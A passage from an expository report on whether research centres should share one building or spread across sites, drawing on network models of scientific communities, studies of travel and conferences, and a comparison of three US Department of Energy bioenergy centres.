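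ATLAS, one of the large experiments on the ring, has nearly 3,000 scientific authors at about 180 institutions in some 40 countries. Many of these institutions designed and built pieces of the detector at home and shipped them to Geneva. Collision data go to computing centres around the world, so a student in Melbourne can search the data for a new particle without leaving Australia. Members also travel to CERN for shifts and meetings, and some live nearby for years.

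This works partly because physicists divided the job into parts whose boundaries could be specified in technical drawings. A team making one layer of sensors needs to know the layer's exact dimensions, power supply and signal format, but doesn't need daily updates on the magnet team's work. Years of planning made this work loosely coupled, in Olson and Olson's sense. ATLAS formed in 1992 and recorded its first collisions in 2009.

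CERN is good evidence that thousands of people with different employers can complete a very complicated project together. It is weaker evidence that a consortium can do so without a main site, because CERN's ATLAS collaboration has an extremely strong hub. Particle physicists who tire of the collaboration have almost nowhere else to go, whereas chemists who tire of a consortium can return to their own laboratories and publish from there.

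### How shared results can bury a good method

Besides letting more people take part, a distributed network may make its members less likely to make the same mistake, because they know less about each other's results. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, worked this out with a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had developed.

Zollman starts with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. Both are unlucky, and get a result that has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each such result changes a researcher's odds as follows:

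new odds = old odds × (0.4 / 0.6)

The most optimistic researcher begins with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Her own bad result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of 56%, so she would continue if she knew only that result. When she also hears about her colleague's result, the odds fall to 0.86, or 46%, and she gives up. The colleague who began at 51% has fallen to 32%, and the two who were already below 50% are even less inclined to try the new treatment. Everybody now works on the old treatment, which they already understand, so nobody gathers more evidence about the new one, and the better treatment is lost. The chance of two unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

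The group's evidence depends on what its members believe, so when all four lose faith at once, the group stops getting evidence, even though none of them has reasoned badly.

Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In one arrangement everybody saw everybody's results. In another the researchers formed a ring, and each saw only the results of her two neighbours. The ring settled on the better method more often but took far longer. Among all possible networks of six people, those with fewer links were generally more reliable, because unlucky results spread slowly enough that somebody usually kept testing.

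A simpler example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a new method works 60% of the time and the familiar one is known to work 50% of the time. Each of five groups runs five trials of the new method and drops it if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials the group knows about.

If five groups pool their 25 trials, they wrongly drop the method when it succeeds 12 times or fewer, which happens about 15% of the time. A group deciding alone wrongly drops it after two or fewer successes in five trials, which happens about 32% of the time. But all five groups drop it only 0.32⁵, or about 0.3%, of the time. Otherwise, at least one group is still testing the method and can show the others that they were wrong.

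Independence also protects bad ideas. Suppose the new method works only 40% of the time. Pooled groups would mistakenly keep it about 15% of the time, but at least one of five separate groups would keep it about 85% of the time. Wu and O'Connor (2023) make the same point about science in general in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*: arrangements that keep several approaches alive can also delay agreement on a successful theory. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how a wasted year in one laboratory compares with permanently losing a good method.

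### A narrow range of problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's original version, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage in reliability fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank when each researcher ran more trials or the group was larger.

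With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, and the ring 100%. The fully connected group needed 20 rounds on average, while the ring needed 1,977. Few funders would accept that delay to gain less than one percentage point in accuracy.

The five groups behave in the same way. The table gives the chance that they wrongly drop the new method.

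| Success rate of new method | Trials per group | Pooled groups drop it | One separate group drops it | All five separate groups drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 15% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 5 | 0.3% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 60% | 25 | 1% | 15% | 0.01% |

When the method is clearly better, or the groups have run many trials, pooling is already so safe that independence adds very little.

Rosenstock and colleagues also point out better remedies than keeping scientists ignorant. Scientists could demand more evidence before they abandon a method, or some could keep testing it even when it looks unpromising. In the example, requiring every group to run 25 trials before anyone drops the method reduces the risk for pooled groups from 15% to about 1%, and everyone can still see all the data. A funder could write such a rule into a grant, whatever the centre's layout.

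Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) never found a case in Zollman's model where a ring, in which each scientist shares results with only two neighbours, was less reliable than a fully connected network. They object that nobody knows which real scientific communities resemble the few settings where the ring is noticeably more reliable. A small field with expensive experiments and rival methods of nearly equal merit might resemble them, but a centre with 300 staff and a steady flow of data probably doesn't.

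### Experiments with people

For *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for good solutions to a complex problem. Well-connected groups did better than poorly connected ones, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a problem that should have favoured the poorly connected groups.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite with 180 data scientists. In each of eight trials, two groups chose the variables for a statistical model of the same data. Members of one group could see the best solutions from the whole group, while members of the other could see only those of four neighbours. The fully connected groups were well ahead after the first round because everyone had copied the best early solution. By the end, the less connected groups had won all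 eight trials, and four of them had found the best possible solution, which no fully connected group did.

People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those in the less connected groups were spread over more of the possible solutions, so they found more with the same amount of exploration. The rules helped the less connected groups, because the software sent participants back to their previous solution whenever a change made it worse, whereas a real scientist can accept a few months of worse results on the way to a better method.

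One explanation for the conflict is how people copy each other. In simulations reported in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), sparse networks did better when people copied the most successful person they could see, while dense networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. Barkoczi and Galesic think the participants in Mason and Watts's study came closer to copying the most common solution, which would explain that study's result.

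The difficulty of the problem may also matter. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) reports simulations in which the network made a difference mainly for problems of moderate difficulty. People could solve the easiest problems under any arrangement, and on the hardest ones, one person's partial solution did little to help others.

A newer model is more useful for a research centre because its simulated researchers don't all have the same skills. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) distinguishes copying a colleague's solution from asking what she would try next in one's place. When the researchers only copied, a sparse network did better than a fully connected one, whose best solution was worse than that of researchers working alone. When they only asked for help, the fully connected network did better, because each extra contact might have a skill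 they lacked. Fully connected groups that asked for help first and copied later did well on both their best and their average results.

For a funder, the distinction is roughly between integrated and parallel work. If the centre exists to combine chemists, modellers and engineers, they need to ask each other for help, and too little communication will hurt their work. If it exists to try five rival routes to the same product, the five teams could easily all copy whichever one has the best first year, and some separation might keep a slower but better route from being abandoned. All of this comes from simulations and short games, and Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, concludes that there is no single answer even to whether more connections are good or bad. In Zollman's judgement, the models and experiments do support the claim that a variety of approaches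 helps on difficult problems.

Having several sites doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas. *Facts and Figuring* (2014) describes an experiment in which groups solved a puzzle like the board game Clue, where players work out who committed a crime. Everyone had the same number of contacts, but in some groups the contacts formed tight clusters, like people at one site of a distributed centre. The clustered groups found more distinct facts for the same number of searches and did best overall, but they proposed fewer distinct theories than groups whose contacts were scattered. People in a tight cluster may persuade each other of the same explanation, even when the next cluster is far away.

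### Separate sites and separate judgement

In Zollman's model, the links represent who sees whose results, regardless of where people work. Five universities that share every result on a weekly call are fully connected, and they can all quickly drop a good method if the first few results are unlucky. Such a centre has the disadvantages of distance but none of the independence. But frequent communication is also the usual advice for making a dispersed project work. A centre could coordinate its sites and still preserve independence by having them share data formats, equipment and finished results while rival teams hold back their preliminary ones.

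Rival teams can also work at one site. ATLAS and CMS are on opposite sides of the same ring at CERN. The two collaborations pursue largely the same physics with different magnet designs and separate analysis teams. In July 2012, both announced that they had found the Higgs boson in their own data, at almost the same mass, which made the discovery far more convincing than one team's result would have been.

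Chance can still mislead separate teams at the same time. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two teams at CERN, both reported a slight excess of photon pairs at about the same energy, and physicists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it. With more data, the excess had disappeared by the following August. Because both teams had kept collecting data, theorists lost some time but the mistake did no lasting damage.

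CERN's member states and their partners had to pay for two enormous detectors to get this check. A smaller institute could do it more cheaply by giving two teams their own leaders and budgets, and promising both that they can continue until a fixed date. Keeping the teams independent would be harder in a shared building, where people eat lunch together and neighbouring laboratories' research topics become more similar over the years, as they did at Jussieu.

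A powerful director could also undo the arrangement. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with the scientist began publishing more in the same field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the scientist before then. The study looked at whole fields rather than institutes, but a junior scientist has even more reason to agree with a director who controls the budget, the laboratory space and the next contract.

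## How far travel, meetings and technology replace a shared building

A distributed centre can fly researchers in for a week, hold meetings by video, or plan the project so that they seldom need either. Flights between existing partners mostly help them coordinate their work, while conferences mostly help researchers find new partners. Giving each site its own task also makes coordination easier, because researchers at different sites then have less to discuss.

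Most collaborations at Jussieu survived separation, but only across a campus. The evidence on travel covers people hundreds of miles apart.

### Cheaper flights

When the low-cost airline Southwest starts flying between two American airports, average fares between them fall by 17% to 19%. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) used these new routes to study 758 pairs of academic chemists who worked at least 200 miles apart and published together at least once between 1993 and 2012. It compared each pair's joint papers before and after Southwest arrived, using pairs whose routes Southwest had not yet entered as a control.

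Joint papers rose by about 66% after Southwest began flying a route, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 110%. The average pair wrote one joint paper every nine years, so the gain is about one extra paper per pair every twenty years. Growing cities or universities are an unlikely explanation, because collaboration had not been rising before the flights began and did not change on routes that Southwest abandoned within two years.

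The sample leaves out chemists who never worked together, even when a cheap flight was available. When Catalini and colleagues counted all joint papers between pairs of city regions, they found a rise of about 17% in chemistry and 64% in biology. These figures are closer to what a funder would see across a whole field.

To explain who travels, they use a model in which two distant partners choose how much effort, *e*, to put into an idea and how much to travel, *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

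payoff = *pqe* − α*e*² / (1 + *t*) − β*t*²

Here *q* is the quality of the idea, *p* is the chance that this pair can make it work, and α and β set the costs of effort and travel. At *t* = 1, effort costs the same as it does between local colleagues, and without any travel it costs twice as much. The best amount of travel is

*t* = (*pq*)² / (8αβ)

so an idea twice as good justifies four times as much travel. If β falls by 17%, the best amount of travel rises by 20%.

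The data fit this explanation reasonably well. After Southwest Airlines arrived, joint papers between chemists in different subfields rose by 95%, compared with 40% for chemists in the same subfield. Papers that relied on specialised equipment also increased, although that estimate comes from only 74 pairs. In the model, pairs travel most for their best ideas, so a centre that gives every pair the same travel allowance would lose some of this benefit.

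Cheap flights also changed who chemists collaborated with. Joint papers more than doubled among pairs in which both chemists were more productive than their department colleagues. But these chemists wrote about half as many papers with their less productive department colleagues as before. Pairs that included a woman did not benefit, possibly because women had less freedom to travel. Catalini and colleagues contrast this with Ding and others' finding that early computer networks helped women scientists. A centre that replaces a building with frequent trips may exclude people who care for children or relatives.

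### A week in the same place

In August 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. The association had already published the programme, which showed who would have met. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used data on 17,467 academics to compare the joint papers these people later wrote with those of participants in earlier years and at a similar conference in the Midwest.

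The cancellation lowered the share of participants who later wrote with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16% of the usual level. In a simpler calculation, the 4,203 people on the programme lost about 76 partnerships. The fall was clear only for partners at different institutions, as one would expect if conferences replace some of colleagues' corridor meetings.

Sharing a session made no detectable difference, unlike sharing a room at Harvard. This may be because panel audiences mostly sit and listen, whereas the Harvard researchers spent their 90 minutes questioning each other.

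Campos and colleagues found no significant fall in the total number of papers participants published. Many probably found other co-authors, though the estimate of this is imprecise. But joint papers by people who had missed the meeting appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average. The conference seems to have done more to match people with suitable co-authors than to increase output. Better matches matter more to a centre that needs a particular combination of skills than to one that needs only papers.

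Smaller meetings give people more time with each other. At a Gordon Research Conference, between 80 and 150 scientists spend a week at a remote site, with free afternoons and a single programme of talks. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) compared 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995 with similar biologists who did not.

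Collaboration with other attendees rose by 9.4% among people who had never published with anyone there, and by 19.5% among those who had. Chai and Freeman added one to every count of joint papers before taking logarithms, so the percentages apply to the count plus one. For people starting from zero, 9.4% means roughly a tenth of a joint paper per attendee per year. Junior researchers gained most, which matters for a centre whose students and postdoctoral researchers change every few years.

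People who want collaborators are more likely to attend, so Chai and Freeman used only the part of attendance that they could predict from distance to the venue, length of career and similarity to the typical attendee. This works if these factors affect joint papers only by changing who attends, but career length almost certainly affects collaboration in other ways. When they analysed all the attendees together, the estimated effect of attending was slightly negative and not significant. The hurricane provides better evidence because people didn't choose whether it affected them.

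*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* found that serving together on a grant review panel for the US National Institutes of Health increased citations between scientists for up to ten years. Those who had met more often cited each other more. This favours repeated meetings over a single launch event, at least for keeping up with each other's work.

### Meetings designed to form teams

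At most conferences, people find their own partners. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a US foundation, runs three-day meetings called Scialogs, designed to create new teams. An algorithm assigns about fifty early-career scientists and ten senior ones to discussions of about ten people and to small groups of three or four. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and write proposals, and the foundation funds five to eight of the proposals.

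In *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues studied four of these meetings, with 4,897 possible pairs of scientists. Pairs who wrote a proposal together had spent 63% more time together than other pairs, with time in small groups weighted more heavily than time in large ones.

The algorithm had produced many almost equally good schedules, and the organisers could have used any of them. For one meeting, Zajdela and colleagues reconstructed 2,500 possible schedules and calculated how much time the eventual partners would have spent together under each. The real schedule gave them more time together than over 99% of the alternatives. If the assigned sessions had no effect, the real schedule should have fallen near the middle.

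They also looked at pairs of strangers who might have shared a small group under one of these schedules. Converted from odds to percentages, their results imply that about 13% of the pairs who did share a group wrote a proposal together, compared with 1.7% of those who did not. At Harvard, 0.28% of same-room pairs applied together.

Scialog participants who wanted funding had three days to find partners among the people present. Across the four meetings studied, 186 of 223 people joined a team. The small groups strongly affected who worked with whom, but many participants would probably have joined some team anyway. Time together had no significant effect on whether a proposal won funding. The foundation's staff helped write the study, though the comparison of schedules would be hard to bias.

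A centre often needs three specialities in one project. Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, looked at trios at the same four meetings. Half an hour in a group of three multiplied the trio's odds of forming a team by 22, while the same amount of weighted time between only two of the three multiplied the odds by 2.4.

The starting odds were about 1 in 20,000, so a 22-fold increase raises them only to about 1 in 900. The estimates also rest on just 52 trios that formed teams, and Zajdela and Landry did not repeat the comparison with alternative schedules. Still, a centre that wants a chemist, a modeller and an engineer to work together has some reason to put all three at one table instead of introducing them in pairs.

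### Meetings on screen

The pandemic moved Scialogs online, which let researchers compare virtual and in-person meetings. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), by Zajdela, Daniel Abrams and others, covers more than 12,000 pairs of scientists at five virtual and four in-person meetings. RealKM's *Brain power* (2022) reports an earlier result from the same research group. At in-person meetings, people who became partners were 1.6 times as likely as others to have interacted in assigned sessions, and at virtual meetings they were twice as likely. The magazine's wording is imprecise, because the 1.6 appears to be the 63% difference in time spent together, not a difference in the likelihood of interacting.

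The higher figure for virtual meetings does not mean that they produced more teams. The researchers think that online participants could meet only in their assigned sessions, because they had no meals or coffee breaks together. A virtual meeting can therefore introduce people, but only those whom the organisers assign to the same session.

Mixing in-person and online attendance creates a further difficulty. Physics Today's *Hybrid scientific conferences* describes an annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society with about 6,000 people in Denver and 1,000 online. Informal contact between the two groups was patchy, and online presenters noticed a lack of visitors more than they would have in a busy hall. A research centre with a large main site could have the same problem every week if people in the meeting room keep talking after the call ends.

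### Planned talk and unplanned talk

Technology helps most when people already know they need to communicate. With a shared document, authors at four universities can edit one draft instead of merging four versions. Video lets a chemist see that a modeller is puzzled. A shared data system could have shown the battery modeller the new electrolyte recipe on the day it changed.

The system works only if the chemist enters the change and the modeller checks for it. It will probably not record that the chemist distrusts last month's measurements, or that an instrument has been making an odd noise. People mention such things when they happen to meet, for example while making tea. Most of the consultations in Toker and Gray's diaries were unplanned.

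A centre can schedule open-ended calls or pair people at random for a weekly chat. This creates some chance meetings, but it doesn't let anyone overhear a problem when they could help. Conferences offer more unplanned conversation. One epigeneticist told Chai and Freeman about hearing of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, during a conversation in a train station on the way to a conference, well before anyone had published on them.

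No trial appears to have randomly assigned whole research teams to one building, a mix of office and remote work, or separate sites, and followed them for several years. Such a trial would provide the most useful evidence on hybrid work. Trials of short tasks and observations of teams that chose their own arrangements are poor substitutes, especially for work that depends on a laboratory.

### Trust when results are disputed

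*Do Conferences Still Matter?* (Social Science Space, 2023) presents an argument by Will Mason-Wilkes and Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists. They think that conferences speed up communication, but that their main value is maintaining the culture of science, including the trust that comes from meeting in person. Without it, they warn, science could come to depend on "weakly tied and low-trust communication networks" such as social media.

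The case for meeting in person is strongest when the science is contested. If two laboratories disagree about whether a faint signal exists, each can blame the other's equipment, and a written description of the methods may not settle the dispute. Other scientists then have to judge how careful the two groups are and whether they would admit a mistake. Face-to-face argument helps them judge this in a way that reading a paper doesn't.

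In *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic*, physicists describe what they gained from meeting in person. One physicist could set up a new collaboration in ten minutes and see at once who was really interested, whereas an enthusiastic email might mean nothing. Another spent an hour at a blackboard answering questions that could have taken weeks by email. A third described a paper that had dragged on for months because its many authors communicated badly at a distance. A heated discussion in person resolved many of the disagreements.

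These accounts are good evidence that meetings save time, but weaker evidence that trust requires them. The physicists were describing meetings they valued, and had no similar group that had built trust online to compare themselves with. Trust can also do harm, since scientists who believe a respected colleague too readily may drop a good method after a few bad results. Still, the argument that trust requires meetings applies more to a new centre than to an old one, because people at a new centre may not yet know whose measurements to rely on.

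Collins also studied a case in which longer visits helped one laboratory reproduce another's measurement. For about twenty years, Western laboratories could not match a Moscow group's measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. A Glasgow group succeeded after the two groups exchanged visits. Part of the difficulty was tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually pass on by working together.

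A doctoral student on a two-month staff exchange at a partner site's lab can learn how to handle a sample and which readings to distrust, and can see how carefully the partner works. One successful exchange doesn't show how often exchanges work. They are most promising when one site has to reproduce another's delicate technique, and least useful when the sites share only finished data.

### Giving each site a whole task

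A centre can also arrange its work so that people need to meet less. The National Research Council's 2015 committee on team science advised leaders of dispersed groups to consider letting each site do part of the work largely on its own, so that people would not have to spend so much time on calls and messages. In Olson and Olson's terms, this makes the work between sites more loosely coupled.

In the earlier illustration, twelve investigators at four sites needed about 20 hours a week to keep up with each other. If each site has its own task and chooses one person to speak for it, only the six pairs among those four people have to talk across sites. The total then falls to 4 hours, less than the 11 hours that twelve people in one building would need.

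However, those hours also let specialists at different sites warn each other directly. A chemist's warning now has to reach her site's representative, then the representative of the modellers' site, and then the modeller. If each person passes it on 80% of the time, it arrives only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Giving each site a whole task suits work whose connections are known in advance, such as building a detector to agreed dimensions. It is risky when the centre exists to foster unexpected connections between specialities.

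The 2015 committee also recommended activities that help dispersed members develop a common vocabulary and way of working. It told leaders to choose technology that fits the project and that participants can use. It also asked organisations to provide training and technical staff. A common vocabulary could prevent the trouble over "yield", and training addresses one of the conditions that Olson and Olson saw groups neglect.

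Funders have been urged to require a collaboration plan in proposals for team research. Such a plan can set out who does what, who may use which data, and how the partners will share authorship and settle disputes. It is best to agree on these things before there are results to dispute. But a plan written to satisfy a funder may go unread, and the partners cannot foresee which results will change the project.

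Someone has to keep the plan up to date. A full-time coordinator can do this, as well as chase contracts, arrange exchanges and notice when two sites are preparing the same samples. Cummings and Kiesler found that projects with more coordination had better outcomes, although they did not test the effect of hiring a coordinator. A coordinator who understands the science can also spot when a delay at one site should change another site's experiment, while one who only organises calls may just add meetings.

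The 2025 National Academies committee wrote after the pandemic had made remote work common. Of the practices it reviewed, team debriefs are a good candidate for hybrid groups because they also work remotely.

### A building, a travel budget and a coordination staff

Chai and Freeman put the cost of a Gordon conference at about $1,000 a person for the week, including meals and a room but not travel. The Crick cost about £650 million to build, or roughly £430,000 for each of its 1,500 or so staff. The table applies these figures to a centre of 200 people. Its other inputs are assumptions: $500 for each journey, $150,000 a year for each coordinator, an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound and a building that lasts forty years.

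| Arrangement | Rough cost per year |
|---|---|
| Two week-long meetings for everyone | $600,000 |
| Three full-time coordinators | $450,000 |
| A building at the Crick's cost per person | $2.8 million, before interest and upkeep |

The meetings also take 400 weeks of working time. If a researcher costs $150,000 for a year of 46 working weeks, that time costs about $1.3 million, more than twice as much as the travel and rooms. Researchers would have spent some of that time in meetings anyway, and people at a good meeting are doing research.

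The figure for the building overstates the extra cost of co-location, because scientists who stay at their universities need laboratories too. If the universities can make good use of the vacated space, that offsets part of the cost. London is also an expensive place to build, and a centre for modellers would cost far less than one for biologists. Depending on these factors, the building could cost little more than the alternatives or several times as much.

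A distributed centre can vary its spending from year to year, which a building does not allow. It could hold four meetings a year while its members are still choosing problems and learning each other's methods, then cut back to one and spend the savings on exchanges between pairs of members whose work turns out to be interdependent.

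## Three bioenergy centres with one mission and three layouts

In 2007 the US Department of Energy gave three research centres the same task and budget, but each organised itself differently. One moved its scientists to a single site, one developed around two universities, and one spread its work across nearly twenty institutions. This is probably the closest thing to a controlled comparison of layouts, though it is far from an experiment.

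The department wanted to make fuel cheaply from stalks, grasses and wood, whose tough cell walls make their sugar hard to reach. Each centre needed plant scientists to develop plants that break down more easily, chemists to free the sugar, and microbiologists to engineer microbes that turn it into fuel. The steps affect each other, because a treatment that frees the sugar can also poison the microbes.

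A workshop in December 2005 had set out the main obstacles. Most or all applicants used the workshop's report as a roadmap, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force Report to Support the Evaluation of New Funding Constructs* (2014). Each of the three winners received $10 million to start up and $25 million a year for five years.

### Who moved and who stayed

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads the Joint BioEnergy Institute in Emeryville, California. *The DOE Bioenergy Research Centers* (Slater, Simmons and colleagues, 2015) reports that the institute brought nearly all its researchers from four national laboratories and three academic institutions to that one site. Most of these partners were in northern California, which let many researchers change laboratories without moving house.

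The institute leased the top floor of a commercial laboratory block within weeks of its first award instead of putting up a building (GlobeSt, *JBEI Takes Top Floor at EmeryStation East*, 2007). A funder who wants everyone in one place can therefore avoid years of construction if a suitable building already has space.

The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center has two main sites, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Michigan State University, about 400 km apart on opposite sides of Lake Michigan. Another 16 institutions belonged to the centre at some point in its first seven years. Its home in Madison, the Wisconsin Energy Institute, opened in April 2013, after the centre's first term.

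Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee led the BioEnergy Science Center. Slater and colleagues, who worked at the three centres, call it "the most virtual" of them. Davison and Gilna (2012), two of its leaders, counted 322 people in 19 institutions, which ranged from Cornell to the University of California, Los Angeles, and included companies that breed trees and grasses. The centre's building at Oak Ridge housed only the administration and the laboratory's own researchers.

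### How samples, data and money moved

At Emeryville, the chemists dissolved plants in ionic liquids, which are salts that melt at low temperatures. Many enzymes and microbes can't tolerate these liquids, so other groups in the same building looked for ones that could. A brochure from the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) describes one resulting process that breaks down the plant and releases its sugar in a single vessel, with no washing between the two steps.

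The Great Lakes centre had to send materials between sites. It set up a pipeline to move plant samples from the field through each laboratory, and an information system that the laboratories shared. One group made hydrolysate, the sugary liquid that comes from broken-down plants, under controlled conditions and supplied it to the people running fermentations.

This arrangement also produced results that drew on several fields. The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's final report describes a 2016 study in which yeast could not grow in hydrolysate from switchgrass harvested in a drought year. The drought had caused the plants to build up extra sugars, which the chemical treatment converted into compounds that stopped the yeast from growing. An agronomist or a yeast specialist working alone would probably have missed the connection.

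Oak Ridge made distance easier to manage by choosing a narrower problem. In *A Decade of Bioenergy Research* (Miller, 2017), its director, Paul Gilna, says the centre arrayed its distributed workforce "around a single point of focus", the question of why plants resist breakdown. The centre standardised a method for inserting genes into switchgrass, which raised the success rate from 20% to over 90% and cut the work from months to weeks. Robots tested tens of thousands of plant samples in the same way, so results from different sites were comparable. Researchers and industrial partners also met at an annual retreat.

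The centres could redirect money by changing partners. Oak Ridge added and dropped about five over the years, and the membership of the Great Lakes centre changed as projects started and finished. A network can do this without emptying a laboratory, whereas a single site usually has to reassign or replace its staff to change direction.

The three centres also shared the department's Joint Genome Institute, which reads and makes DNA and devoted 30% of its effort to them. When one centre needed less than its share of DNA sequencing in a quarter, the others could use the rest. Distance hardly matters for this kind of service, because a laboratory can specify exactly what it wants and post a sample.

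### Ten years of results

Oak Ridge Today (2017) and Biofuel Daily give totals for the Oak Ridge and Great Lakes centres over roughly their first ten years. TeselaGen, a software company that grew out of the Emeryville institute, reprinted that institute's figures. The U.S. Department of Energy (2018) lists staff and start-ups by centre and gives combined totals for the rest. The table uses a budget of $260 million for each centre, which is the start-up money plus $25 million a year for ten years.

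| | Emeryville | Great Lakes | Oak Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | One site | Two main universities | Distributed |
| Scientific staff over ten years | 150 | 325 | 250 |
| Papers | 672 | Almost 1,100 | 929 |
| Inventions disclosed | About 275 | 154 | 190 |
| Licences and options | 85 | 89 | 21 |
| Start-ups | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Papers per $10 million | 26 | 42 | 36 |
| Papers per member of staff | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

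Emeryville's invention figure is the combined total of 619 minus the figures for the other two centres. The staff figures exclude students and postdoctoral researchers.

The single-site institute published the fewest papers per dollar and the most per staff member. The difference in staff numbers comes partly from overheads, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Comparison of Research Center Funding Modalities* (2015). Universities and national laboratories charge different rates, and the centres with more university faculty had more senior investigators for the same grant. A professor who works at the centre one day a week may also count as a full staff member. The budget leaves out contributions from host institutions and states, so neither ratio is a clean measure of productivity.

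Emeryville had no obvious head start either. Slater and colleagues found that all three centres were publishing at a steady rate by about the third year. Olson and Olson's work suggests that the early years are the hardest for a dispersed team, but the number of papers doesn't reflect this. Many early papers, though, may have come from work that laboratories had begun before they joined.

Researchers at Oak Ridge disclosed more inventions than those at Great Lakes, but their centre reported only 60 patent applications, compared with 168 at Great Lakes, and a quarter as many licences. Oak Ridge seems to have fallen behind after the research was done.

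The centres handled inventions differently. At Emeryville, one official could sign licences for every partner. At Great Lakes, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the university's long-established patent and licensing body, managed the whole portfolio. Oak Ridge relied on a council of technology-transfer staff from its partner institutions. If this difference caused the gap, the remedy is a common agreement on who can sign, which a distributed centre can adopt without moving its partners into one building.

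Licence counts may exaggerate the gap, however. The department lists twelve companies that had licensed technology from Oak Ridge, six from Great Lakes and three from Emeryville. Four of the six Great Lakes licensees were the centre's own start-ups, and one of these, Hyrax Energy, lasted only from 2011 to 2018. The Great Lakes count of 168 patent applications also includes international ones, so a single invention may appear several times.

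In a 2015 case study, the U.S. Department of Energy reported that the Emeryville institute's disclosures, licences and start-ups per dollar were consistently at least as high as those of the top three US universities. But a university's research budget also pays for fields such as astronomy and history, which produce few patents. The Great Lakes centre had about as many licences as Emeryville on the same grant, so the comparison with universities doesn't show that Emeryville's shared site was responsible for its results.

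None of these counts measures integration. The nearest figures come from Slater and colleagues, who report that the share of Great Lakes papers involving more than one laboratory rose for four years and then stayed at around 70%. At Oak Ridge, 35% of papers had authors from more than one institution. The two figures aren't comparable, because a paper by two laboratories in Madison counts towards the first but not the second. Slater and colleagues give no such figure for Emeryville, where it would be most useful.

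### Reviews and renewals

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force examined the programme in 2014 and wrote that the bioenergy centres appeared to be a good example of science carried out within a project management structure. It found the record of the department's newer energy innovation hubs more uneven. It noted that Emeryville was uniquely consolidated and Oak Ridge highly distributed, but it did not rank them.

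Comparing the three layouts would have been hard. The department treated the centres as one programme but had them reviewed separately until the third year, and a panel that sees only one centre can't judge whether another layout would have done better. The task force asked for a single committee to review all three periodically and compare their effectiveness. It also wanted reviewers to judge how far each centre had worked in teams, and warned against defining success by papers and patent applications alone.

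The task force said the start of the programme had shown that academics lacked experience in managing large efforts across several institutions as high-performing teams. It suggested management training for any similar scheme. It didn't say which centre had struggled, and all three employed academics. Even so, its remark suggests that some early problems that look like effects of distance may have come from inexperienced management, which a shared building would not fix.

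All three centres passed their first renewal in 2012 and kept their $25 million a year. Each had to submit a proposal for outside review, but nobody else could apply. Renewal therefore shows that reviewers thought a centre was good enough to continue, not that they judged it better than a rival with a different layout.

In 2017 the department chose four centres in an open competition. The winners were Emeryville, Great Lakes, Oak Ridge's successor centre, called the Center for Bioenergy Innovation, and a new centre led by the University of Illinois. Biofuels Digest's *In search of next-gen bioproducts and fuels, DOE invests $40M* lists 14 partners for the new Oak Ridge centre, nine of which had belonged to the old one in 2014. The Oak Ridge centre therefore remained distributed, though its name and some of its partners changed.

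Emeryville's partners had meanwhile become more scattered, with Clemson University in South Carolina and Iowa State University among them. The Great Lakes centre changed its research plan to focus on crops grown on land unsuitable for farming (Eastman, 2017, *DOE provides next-phase funding for the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center*). The reviewers were judging new proposals as well as old results, so their decisions are weak evidence about layout.

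The department later renewed all four centres with $590 million, according to Biofuels Digest's *DOE renews its four Bioenergy Research Centers with $590M in funding*. The Emeryville, Great Lakes and Oak Ridge centres were still running in August 2026, so each of the three layouts has proved workable for almost two decades.

### What the layouts can explain

With only three centres, chance could produce almost any ranking. If layout made no difference, the single-site institute would still come first on any given measure a third of the time. The centres also chose their own layouts, so the comparison is subject to selection effects. Emeryville could bring its researchers together because most of its partners were nearby, whereas Oak Ridge had picked specialists from across the country.

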